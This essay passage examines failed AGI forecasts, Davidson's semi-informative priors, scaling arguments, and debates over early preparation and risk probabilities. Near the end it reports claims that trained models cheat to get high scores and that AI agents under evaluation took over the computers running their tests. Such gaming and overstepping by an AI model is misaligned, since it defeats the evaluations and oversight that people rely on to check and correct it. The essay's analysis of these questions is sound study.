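Someone who started at 1/2 thought in 1956 that AGI was almost certain within twenty years. They gave seventy years without it only a 1.4% chance, so the failure should shock them. Someone who started at 1/300 gave that outcome an 81% chance, so they have little to revise.

The row for 1/21 is the closest to Simon's view, since it gives AGI an even chance within twenty years. Someone who agreed with him at the start should by now have cut the twenty-year chance by almost two thirds. But his mistake gives someone who never believed him little reason to lower their estimate.

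Under the formula, the chance of success reaches 50% when *m* equals *N* − 1 + *n*, so each year of failure lengthens the median wait by one year and moves the median date two years later. If *N* is 2, the median wait is the age of the field plus one year, which is almost exactly Turchi's gloomy joke about fusion. Someone who knew only that AI hadn't succeeded yet should therefore push the date back faster than "always twenty years away" implies. Nobody is in that position, because researchers also see what their systems can do.

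Critics can argue for a much bigger drop by assuming that AGI had to be either easy or very hard. Suppose that in 1956 someone thought the yearly chance of AGI was equally likely to be 5% or 0.1%. They would have put the chance of AGI within twenty years at about 33%. The probability of seventy years without AGI is about 3% if the yearly chance is 5%, and 93% if it is 0.1%. By 2026 they would have nearly ruled out the 5% rate, and would put the chance of AGI within the next twenty years at under 4%. Davidson accepts that an update this large could be reasonable for someone who knew beforehand that AGI would be either very easy or very hard to develop, but he doesn't think we know that.

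### Davidson's estimate

Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and heard each year how much work and computing power had gone into AI, and that AGI hadn't arrived. He asks how likely this person should have thought it, in 2021, that AGI would arrive by 2036. He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, without costing more than a human would.

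Davidson first tries a rule that the mathematician Laplace proposed for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. This is the case where *N* is 2, and it gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson thinks this is far too high, because the same rule gives AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and a 91% chance in the first ten. The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of how long a trial lasts. The chance for the first ten years is 83% if a trial lasts two years instead of one, and 99% if it lasts a month.

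Any sensible answer therefore needs a better starting chance, and Davidson looks for one in four reference classes.

| Reference class | Implied chance in the first year | How informative he finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | At least 1/3000; 1/300 on a cautious estimate, 1/50 on an optimistic one | Most |
| Inventions that transform work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
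| High-impact technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on stricter assumptions | Weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

The evidence for the technologies in the first row is a list of 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. The list leaves out fields that failed, so Davidson lowers his estimate. He considers all four arguments fairly weak and settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 in the middle. Using 1/300 and the 64 years of failure by the end of 2020, the chance of AGI in the 16 years to 2036 is 16/(299 + 64 + 16), or about 4%.

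Calendar years are a crude measure of effort, though, since a year when thousands of people work on AI should count for more than a year when a few dozen do. Davidson instead counts every 1% increase in the total research ever done as one trial. He estimates that this total has grown by about 11% a year in AI, compared with 4.3% for American research as a whole. A year of AI research therefore contains about 2.5 times as many trials as a year in a typical field. Multiplying both the past and future years by 2.5 gives 40/(299 + 160 + 40), or 8%.

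The chance doubles even though this method also counts far more past failures. With a starting chance of 1/300, the extra failures lower the chance only slightly, while the extra attempts before 2036 raise it a lot. Under Laplace's rule these effects would cancel out, and the chance would stay at 20%.

Davidson also tries counting increases in the computing power that developers use for the largest AI system, which gives about a 15% chance of AGI by 2036. This estimate is higher partly because the count starts later. If nobody could have built AGI before computers approached the power of the brain, failures before about 2000 are weak evidence about the chance of success afterwards. That fits Moravec's view that early programs ran on hopelessly slow machines. The result also depends on future spending. With a starting chance of 1/300, Davidson's main calculation gives 7% if the largest training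 run by 2036 costs $100 million and 13% if it costs $100 billion.

Davidson combines these methods, gives a 10% weight to AGI being impossible, and gets an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he finds plausible give 1% to 18% by 2036. He concludes that the failure to build AGI so far is "not strong evidence" for a low chance by 2036. He argues that anyone who puts that chance below about 5% must be relying mainly on a belief that AGI was always likely to take hundreds or thousands of years. A critic who believes this needs reasons other than Simon's missed deadline.

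### What the calculation leaves out

Davidson leaves out evidence about how close current systems are to AGI, which he admits is the most important evidence for some people. Leaving it out can make his estimates too high or too low. In 2021 he thought his figures for the next few years were too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. A reader in 2026 who finds today's systems far more capable could think the same figures are too low.

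Davidson also assumes that every trial has the same chance of success. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains this with diagrams. He also tested a version in which researchers have to complete several steps in order, so that success in the early years is almost impossible. After a few decades, its yearly chance was within a factor of two of the simple version's, because someone who doesn't know how many steps remain has to allow that there may be only one. A reader who commented on a LessWrong copy of the Epoch guide called the whole approach "useless" because AI research has no clear first trial with a sensible probability. That is too harsh given Davidson's test, but the reader is right that the starting chance is a judgement rather than a measurement, and the result depends on it more than on anything else.

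Another objection, from a comment on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, is that the same starting chance should apply to mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality and accurate forecasts ten years ahead. Davidson partially answers this by considering a class of high-impact technologies that scientists were already working on. If each had a high chance of arriving in any given year, several should arrive every decade, and he doesn't expect that many. He therefore uses this class to limit the starting chance for AGI, but he puts little trust in the exact limit.

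A reader discussing Davidson's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum argues for a nearer date by counting people instead of years. If the number of people interested in AI forecasts grows exponentially until AGI arrives, most of them live close to its arrival, so anyone now wondering about the date is probably close to it too. But someone could have made the same argument in 1970, when the field was also growing fast, and would have been wrong.

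### Which past cases should count?

The track-record form of the failed-forecast argument uses a much narrower reference class than Davidson does: earlier forecasts of AGI. Every forecast in that class whose date has passed was wrong. But this must be true of any technology that doesn't exist yet, so an unbroken record of failure doesn't show whether the technology will arrive next year or never. In 1902, every forecast of powered flight whose date had passed had also been wrong, and the Wright brothers flew in 1903.

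The failed forecasts aren't independent evidence. Armstrong and Sotala's collection had 15 forecasts that had expired by 2012, and all 15 were wrong for the same reason, that AGI hadn't arrived. If they were independent trials, Laplace's rule would give the next forecast a 1 in 17 chance of coming true. If they count as one failure, the same rule gives it a 1 in 3 chance. Neither estimate is very reliable, but the difference between them comes entirely from how the failures are counted.

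Critics could use a broader class, such as all forecasts by AI researchers about their own field. That class includes successes as well as failures, so it can help us judge the forecasters. But recent forecasts mostly set dates too early for practical promises and too late for many test scores, so they don't support moving every date later as a rule.

No formula picks the right reference class, but it is reasonable to choose one that fits the question. One can judge how far to trust a forecaster by looking at others with similar evidence and incentives, and estimate how long AGI might take by looking at how long other ambitious technologies took. People who make the failed-forecast argument tend to mix these questions, treating a list of people who were wrong as a measure of how hard AGI is to build.

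### Replies from people who take AGI seriously

Bostrom attributes the missed dates to technical difficulties that were greater than the pioneers foresaw. He thinks this leaves open how great the difficulties are and how much work remains. A problem that looks hopelessly complicated sometimes has a surprisingly simple solution, though he adds that the reverse is probably more common.

Bostrom doesn't ignore the record of past failures. The surveys in his book gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. He thought the remaining 10% was too low for later dates, and mentioned that AI researchers have often underestimated how hard it is to make systems work reliably in the real world. Suppose someone agrees, and gives a 20% chance that the experts have missed an obstacle that will delay human-level AI until after 2100. The chance by 2040 then falls from 50%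 to 40%, and the chance by 2075 falls from 90% to 72%, so human-level AI by 2075 is still likely.

Bostrom has made a forecast of his own that could still prove wrong. His 1998 paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of this century, a deadline that is still about seven years away.

A more general reply is that examples of failure prove very little if somebody went looking for them. In 2024 a thread on social media compared fears about AI with old fears about coffee, which had turned out to be harmless. But everyone already knew that some fears are groundless. Others weren't, and people worried too little about tobacco and leaded petrol. To learn anything about AI from such examples, one would need to know which kind of mistake is more common in cases like this one, and a few chosen stories can't settle that. (The coffee story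 isn't even a clear false alarm. Kings feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and political organising in coffee houses did contribute to the French Revolution.)

This reply works well against the coffee example but less well against Simon's forecast, because coffee has nothing to do with AI, while Simon was an AI expert making the same kind of claim. His forecast is weak evidence about how far to trust AI researchers.

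Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and has long warned about the dangers of AI, collects examples of the opposite mistake in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), where people thought a technology was further away than it was. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium couldn't sustain a nuclear chain reaction, but three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky thinks important technologies very often still seem decades away five years before they arrive, even to the people building them.

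These cases weaken the testimony of sceptics just as Simon's case weakens that of optimists. Suppose again that AGI has a 10% chance of being near, and that sceptics say "far" 90% of the time when it is far. If they say "far" only 10% of the time when it is near, hearing them cuts the chance to about 1%. If the Wright and Fermi cases show that even insiders say "far" half the time when success is near, the chance falls only to about 6%. So these cases are a reason to give sceptics' forecasts less weight, but they can't raise the chance above the original 10%.

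### What the critics can answer

Critics can fairly object that Yudkowsky chose cases in which the forecaster turned out to be wrong. We remember what Wright said in 1901 because he flew in 1903. Plenty of inventors must have said "fifty years" about machines that took fifty years or never worked, but nobody collects their remarks. Fermi's case is also weaker than it looks, because someone who is 90% confident should be wrong one time in ten.

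The history of AI also includes predictions that were too optimistic. In a MetaFilter discussion of the essay (2017), a reader asked whether AI hadn't had "the exact opposite problem", since it had been ten years away for longer than the reader had been alive. That is a good reply to anyone who treats Wright as typical. If AI researchers usually err towards optimism, we should discount their forecasts more when they say AGI is near than when they say it is far. The surprises since 2021 make this less clear than it was in 2017, at least for forecasts of AI's performance on tests.

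Another answer is that most people have little to go on except what experts tell them. A 2016 article in MIT Technology Review that criticized Bostrom conceded that surveys have limited scientific value, but noted that they were the one source of data Bostrom himself had used. It added that extrapolating from the current state of AI was difficult because nobody had a quantitative measure of progress towards human-level intelligence. People with so little other evidence who discount the experts have to rely on a starting estimate, which is low for an ambitious technology. If they use Davidson's 1/300 a year, the chance of AGI within twenty years is about 5%.

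This is the best version of the critics' case, and it is respectable. But the low probability comes from the general difficulty of ambitious projects, and the failed forecasts only remove a reason to raise it. Outsiders also depend less on testimony than they did in 2016, because METR's measurements, despite their limits, give them something to check. Muehlhauser thought that about a week's study would have been enough to see that the optimism of the 1960s was unjustified.

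When defenders of today's forecasts point to such measurements, critics can answer that people have said "this time is different" before. Muehlhauser recounts that a 1982 Fortune article opened with the question of whether AI was on the threshold of a breakthrough. Patrick Winston of MIT told the magazine that researchers had been locked into "ever-increasing exaggeration" when money was hard to find. The new enthusiasm ended in disappointment, as he had worried it would.

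Listeners should discount the bare claim that "this time is different" as they would any other testimony. A specific difference that outsiders can check can be evidence, but its weight depends on how likely it would be to appear if AGI were still far away. If the chance that AGI is near starts at 5%, an observation that is five times as likely if AGI is near as if it is far away raises that chance to about 21%. An observation that is equally likely either way leaves it at 5%. In 1982 no single program could write software, translate between languages and solve competition mathematics, so the excitement then rested on much less evidence. But AI has had only two earlier booms, which is too few to show how impressive its progress can look while AGI is still far away.

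## How do those who expect AGI use the same history?

People who expect AGI also cite the founders' missed dates. Some think Simon and Minsky were right about where AI was heading and wrong only about how long it would take. Others argue that if nobody can predict when AGI will arrive, people should prepare for it early.

### Right but early

When his chess prediction failed, Simon defended his record by keeping the prediction and multiplying the wait by four. Retellings of the Dartmouth workshop often treat the whole field similarly. Papadimitriou, in the Greek podcast episode *#01*, calls the founders' optimism excessive and dates AI's first really impressive results to the 2010s, but he adds that things were already under way in 1956. TechRadar's *The $13,500 that changed the fate of humanity*, named for the budget in the Dartmouth proposal, credits the proposal with laying the foundation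 for one of the most consequential technologies in history. It also quotes McCarthy, who said in 1979 that the computer revolution "hasn't happened yet" but expected that it would.

Dartmouth announced a three-day conference in October 2026 for the workshop's seventieth anniversary. According to Dartmouth's *"What Must Remain Human?" Conference*, the subject would be "not what AI can do, but what humans must do in its presence". Domani's *Tra delusioni e controversie, settant'anni fa la "nascita" dell'intelligenza artificiale* notes how far this reverses the founders' question, which was whether machines can solve problems once reserved for people. The organisers seem to think that question is mostly settled, although they also planned to ask where AI falls short.

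Henshall (2024), in *When Might AI Outsmart Us?*, quotes Simon's prediction about "any work that a man can do" alongside a forecast by Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, who sees a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. Henshall admits that it is tempting to dismiss Legg as another pioneer who hasn't learnt from history, but answers that AI is progressing rapidly. For example, GPT-3.5 scored 213 out of 400 on an American bar exam, and GPT-4 scored 298 months later.

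That defends Legg but not Simon. Legg can point to evidence that nobody had in 1960, and he claims less than Simon did, since he gives a 50% chance that AGI will not have arrived by the end of 2028.

### What do the successes prove?

The claim that the founders were right but early is easiest to believe for someone who looks only at the predictions that came true. TechRadar's *How Arthur C Clarke predicted the rise of AGI* (2026) praises an interview that the science fiction writer gave in 1964. Clarke said that computers were "complete morons" but would start to think in another generation and would eventually out-think their makers. He also expected great apes, dolphins and whales to become useful servants. The article mentions the animals but highlights the prediction about machines.

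Even Clarke's prediction that machines would start to think hasn't come true yet. TechRadar itself says humanity is nowhere near AGI. Clarke expected thinking machines within a generation, which would mean by 1994 if a generation is thirty years.

Another problem is that nobody can refute the claim that AGI is merely late unless the person making it sets a deadline. Suppose that in 1960 one forecaster gave AGI a 90% chance of arriving within twenty years and another gave it 20%. The first therefore saw a 10% chance that AGI wouldn't arrive by 1980, and the second saw an 80% chance, so its absence in 1980 favoured the second forecaster by eight to one. A third person who said only "someday" gave no probabilities, so the absence of AGI in 1980 didn't count against their forecast, and they can still claim success if it arrives in 2300.

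A forecast can also come true for reasons the forecaster didn't have. Alchemists thought they could turn other metals into gold, and physicists did it in the twentieth century with nuclear reactions, but that was no evidence for the alchemists' theories.

I. J. Good's reasons for expecting intelligent machines are a similar case. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he wrote that designing such a machine would require a better understanding of the brain, human thought, or both. Almost forty of the paper's roughly fifty pages are about meaning, memory and groups of brain cells that fire together. Hackaday's *Musing On AI From 1964* (2026) points out that people still don't fully understand how the brain works. Engineers built today's language models anyway, by training them to predict text. Learning and raw computing power also eventually beat most programs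 that imitated human reasoning, which was Simon's approach.

The Dartmouth proposal conjectured that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. It didn't specify a method, so success by any method supports the conjecture, and artificial neural networks were one of the proposal's topics. Recent progress is therefore evidence that AI's founders were right about what is possible, but not that they had good grounds for the dates they predicted.

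Hindsight can be unfair to doubters too. In *On being wrong about AI*, Aaronson says that people who worry about AI mocked him for a 2009 podcast in which he said he knew of no principle that ruled out superhuman AI, but was radically uncertain how long it would take. If superhuman AI arrives next year, that won't refute him, because a forecast spread over a very long period still gives early dates some chance. It would only show that someone who had put more weight on the right date made a better forecast.

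### From "late" to "inevitable"

Anyone who describes AGI as late has already assumed that it will arrive, just as calling a train late implies that it hasn't been cancelled. Someone who assumes that AGI will arrive can easily go on to say that it must.

Henshall finds that step in the *scaling hypothesis*, which he says many people at the biggest AI companies believe. It holds that training models with more and more computing power and data "will inevitably lead to AGI", perhaps with a few small technical advances. The main evidence is a set of *scaling laws*, which predict, from the computing power used to train a language model, how well it will guess a missing word. Sam Altman told TIME that these laws made him realise in 2019 that AGI might come much sooner than most people thought. By 2025 he was "confident we know how to build AGI".

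Scaling laws describe how well AI systems predict words, so forecasting AGI from them requires another assumption. An Epoch AI model described by Henshall assumes that a system that can reproduce a kind of text almost perfectly can also do the work of producing it, so a system that reproduces scientific papers without fault could replace scientists. On this assumption, the model gave a 50% chance that AI would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did by 2033, though Epoch AI's own researchers tended to expect slower progress.

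The missed dates affect these claims in different ways:

| Claim | Effect of the missed dates |
|---|---|
| AGI is possible | None, because every technology misses the dates that people set too early |
| AGI is near | They reduce the weight of experts' word, but don't show that AGI is far away |
| AGI will almost certainly arrive by a stated year | They count heavily against people who talk this way |
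| AGI is inevitable | None directly, because the claim has no date |

People can think that AGI will probably arrive this century without thinking that it is near. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave AGI a 1% chance by 2030 and a 75% chance by 2100.

Critics can also blur the distinctions. A 2016 talk, *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, describes Bostrom as arguing that an intelligence explosion is "both dangerous and inevitable given a set of modest assumptions". The inevitability therefore depends on all the assumptions being true. If an argument needs five independent assumptions and each has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

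Treating AGI as inevitable can also make AI's present harms look acceptable. Hanna and Bender cite Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, who said people shouldn't worry about AI's greenhouse gas emissions because AGI will solve climate change. The emissions, which are certain, might be worth accepting if AGI were also certain to solve climate change, but it is not.

People who want to slow AI down have their own reason to reject the idea that AGI is inevitable. Asking for a slowdown makes sense only if governments or companies can stop AGI, or at least delay it or change how it arrives.

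### The TESCREAL critique

Hanna and Bender recommend *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), in which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres blame the pursuit of AGI on a family of ideologies. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, and longtermists give great moral weight to the far future. Gebru and Torres argue that the seven movements share members, funders and a vision of a technological utopia, and that they have roots in twentieth-century eugenics, the attempt to improve the human population through selective breeding.

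On this view, AGI is a goal that a group of people chose, not the natural destination of computer science, and other people could choose differently. Engineers test a product against a description of what it is for, and Gebru and Torres also argue that nobody can write such a description for a system that is supposed to do everything. They therefore recommend building systems with a narrow, well-defined purpose.

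The engineering argument is the stronger part because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives and it applies to systems people already use. A maker can still test a general system on particular jobs, but not on every job users will find for it.

Simon, Minsky and McCarthy were already pursuing human-level machines in the 1950s, decades before effective altruism or longtermism existed. Those movements therefore can't explain the original forecasts, though they may explain some of the money and enthusiasm behind AGI now. The movements also disagree about what to do. Hanna and Bender contrast Kurzweil, who looks forward to superhuman AI, with Yudkowsky, who fears that it will wipe people out. They regard these as two versions of one belief in a godlike machine. That description may be fair, but why people want to build such a machine is a separate question from whether it would work.

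### Good's warning

The case for preparing early often starts with a paragraph in Good's 1965 paper. Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people in every intellectual activity could design better machines. The result would be an "intelligence explosion", and the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

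The blogger Jeff Kaufman had only seen people cite that paragraph until November 2026, when he read the whole paper the day after attending a protest for AI regulation. In *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (jefftk, 2026), he describes being struck by how different the opening sentence seems today. In that sentence, Good claimed that "the survival of man" depended on building an ultraintelligent machine soon. Kaufman thinks Good was afraid that people would destroy themselves without one. The timing fits this interpretation, since the paper grew partly out of a talk in October 1962, the month of the Cuban missile crisis, according to a note quoted in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*.

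So Good thought the danger was a reason to hurry, but he later changed his mind. James Barrat reports in *Our Final Invention* that in 1998 Good suspected the word "survival" in that sentence should be "extinction", because international competition would prevent people from stopping a machine takeover.

Good's dates were poor. He thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably arrive by 2000. Hackaday notes that he also thought large computers might commonly run at a billion pulses per second by 1980, a speed that ordinary processors reached around 2000. But his warning about control concerns what would happen if people built such a machine, so it remains worth considering whatever the date.

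Better designs may be harder to find, which leaves a gap in Good's argument that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. If each machine works twice as fast as the last one but its successor takes three times as much work to design, each step takes 50% longer than the one before, and progress slows.

### Rutherford, Szilard and Mars

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, uses a story from physics in *Human Compatible* (2019) to argue that experts can miss a breakthrough that is about to happen. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his time, said that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech in London the next day. On a walk afterwards, he realised that if one neutron could make an atom release two, and each of those could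 do the same to another atom, the chain reaction would double in size at every step.

Russell concludes that a problem can go from seemingly impossible to essentially solved in less than a day. If AGI depends on a missing insight, the lack of any visible route to it doesn't show that it is far away.

"Essentially solved" is too strong, because Szilard didn't know which element would work. Chemists in Berlin split uranium in December 1938, Fermi's team produced the first chain reaction in 1942, and the first atomic bomb exploded in 1945, almost twelve years after the walk. Russell also chose a case in which the expert was wrong, as Yudkowsky did with Wright and Fermi. But the long delay supports the argument for preparing early, because Szilard used the time to try to keep the research secret. He had the British Admiralty keep his patent secret, and in 1939 he asked other physicists not to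 publish their results. A French team published anyway, so his early preparation only partly worked.

The most common objection to preparing for AGI is that it is too soon. *Will artificial intelligence outsmart humankind?* (Walsh, 2025) describes people who dismiss the danger as too distant and point to the self-driving cars that companies promised long ago. The computer scientist Andrew Ng has compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell answered that a better comparison would be a plan to move everybody to Mars without considering what they would breathe.

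When to start preparing for AGI depends on how long preparation takes as well as when AGI arrives. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave AGI a 21% chance of arriving by 2050. If learning to control it took 25 years, work that started in 2025 would, by their estimate, have a 21% chance of finishing too late. According to Henshall, Katja Grace argues for preparing now because 10% of the experts in her survey gave AI at least a 50% chance of being able to do any human task by 2030. Her suggestions include safety research, mandatory safety tests, and coordination between companies and countries developing powerful AI.

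But preparing too early can waste effort. A safety researcher who took Good's paper as a guide in 1965 would have studied groups of brain cells, and little of that work would help control a language model. The argument for preparing early is stronger for measures that are useful whatever method produces AGI, such as governments employing people who understand AI.

### Does crying wolf do harm?

Marcus accepts much of the case for preparing. He thinks society should work much harder on AI safety and that even ten or twenty years is "not a lot". But in March 2026 he argued that people who had warned that AGI was imminent had undermined their own aim of slowing AI down. By insisting that language models were about to change the world, he said, they gave AI companies free publicity and helped persuade the White House that the technology was vital to national survival.

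Marcus's main example is a dispute between Anthropic and Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon. In Marcus's account, Dario Amodei refused to let the military use his company's AI for mass surveillance or for drones that operate without human control. Hegseth then turned to OpenAI, which signed a contract that Marcus considers weak and full of loopholes. Casey Mock, whom Marcus quotes at length, thinks those who gave warnings failed to foresee this because they expected politicians to respond sensibly to careful arguments and didn't account for spite, impulsiveness and ideology.

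Marcus also fears a "boy-who-cried wolf situation when true AGI does arrive". False alarms can waste people's time and also make them less likely to respond to a real danger. Suppose that responding to an alarm costs $1 million and that responding to a real danger saves $100 million. Responding is then worthwhile if more than one alarm in a hundred is real. But if each false alarm makes 10% of the remaining listeners stop paying attention, only about 12% are left after twenty false alarms. If the savings fall in proportion, the response to the real danger saves about $12 million instead of $100 million.

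That is a good argument against careless warnings, but not against warnings in general. False alarms don't rule out a real danger later, and in the fable the wolf does eventually come. Someone who says that AGI will come within three years has raised a false alarm if it doesn't, but the same isn't true of someone who says that it might come within ten years and that this chance is worth preparing for.

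It's harder to show that the warnings caused the race. Marcus says only that they "perhaps in part" explain Hegseth's behaviour. Companies had their own reasons to promote their products, and a government that wants better weapons doesn't need a warning about extinction to take an interest in AI. Those who gave the warnings still share some responsibility, because a few of them also run the companies. As Walsh notes, Altman has been warning about the risks of AI for a decade and also gains from talking up what his company's technology can do.

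Marcus's charge also relies on a forecast of his own. In a draft from the summer of 2025, he listed the failings of language models, such as making things up and planning badly, and wrote that expecting all of them to be solved in 24 to 36 months "beggars belief". That period ends between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

Some recent warnings depend less on forecasts than on what AI systems have already done. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, called for immediate action in three lectures. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, say that training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them, and that penalties sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the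 computers running their evaluation. Christiano thinks the incident followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would.

By Christiano's account, the agents didn't treat people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. Those are big differences from what the warning describes, and a critic could fairly say that they are what the warning is about. Christiano also thinks that AI models could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027. If they don't, critics will probably add his statement to the list of false alarms, even though he said only that it could happen.

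Mowshowitz is the bluntest about the record. He says that "past predictive failures are not what is important" and that what happens next matters instead. That is too dismissive, because most listeners can't judge the evidence themselves and need to know how far to trust the people who interpret it. His practical advice is better. He thinks a plan is bad if it assumes that superintelligence won't arrive in 2027, or if it fails when superintelligence takes longer.

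### Can governments use the probabilities?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should ignore forecasts of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, consider three ways a forecaster could justify such a number:

- **Past cases.** Insurers estimate the risk of a car accident from earlier accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction caused by AI has no comparable reference class, and that animal extinctions and the industrial revolution reveal nothing about losing control of a superintelligent machine.
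- **A theory.** Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid strike because they understand the physics and have seen thousands of small impacts. Nobody has an equivalent theory of technological progress and politics.
- **Judgement.** Without past cases or a theory, forecasters can only guess, and their guesses vary enormously. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, at least a hundred times the figure that the lowest quarter of superforecasters gave.

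Russell asks whether people who detected an asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 50 years would wait 49 years before doing anything. They wouldn't, but they would know that the asteroid was coming, which weakens the analogy with AGI.

A good track record is weak evidence that a forecaster can judge rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, but one never gives a figure below 1% and so would overestimate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. Under a common scoring rule, it would still take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would come out ahead, because few events are that unlikely and the error on each one barely affects the score. That figure assumes the two answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, a rough calculation gives about 100,000 forecasts, still far more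 than anyone will ever score.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates are too high. People who think AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The same scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to guess high.

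They object mainly to burdensome policies, such as restrictions on releasing AI models for anyone to use and modify. They think a government that limits people's freedom owes those people an explanation based on more than a guess. They want policies that would help even if the risk turned out to be negligible.

Aryeh Englander replied in a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI Snake Oil. If nobody can estimate the risk, he argued, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, or that restrictions are likely to increase the risk, as their essay claims. He agreed that policies should make sense across a range of estimates, but wanted that range to include high ones. The same argument applies to people who use the failed forecasts to show that AGI is safely distant, because if AGI has no good reference class, seventy years of disappointment aren't a good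 one either.

A rough probability estimate can still be enough to make a decision. A commenter on one of Marcus's posts suggested working out how high the probability would have to be to justify a given policy. Suppose a policy would cut the chance of a disaster by a tenth, and the disaster would cost 10,000 times as much as the policy. The policy is worthwhile if the chance of the disaster is above 1/(0.1 × 10,000), or 0.1%. Both the median expert and the median superforecaster in the tournament would support it. If the policy cost ten times as much, the threshold would be 1%, and only the median expert would support it. The quarter of superforecasters with the lowest estimates might well reject both versions. So the disagreement about probabilities matters most for expensive measures, and less for those such as safety research and testing, which cost little compared with what they might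 prevent.
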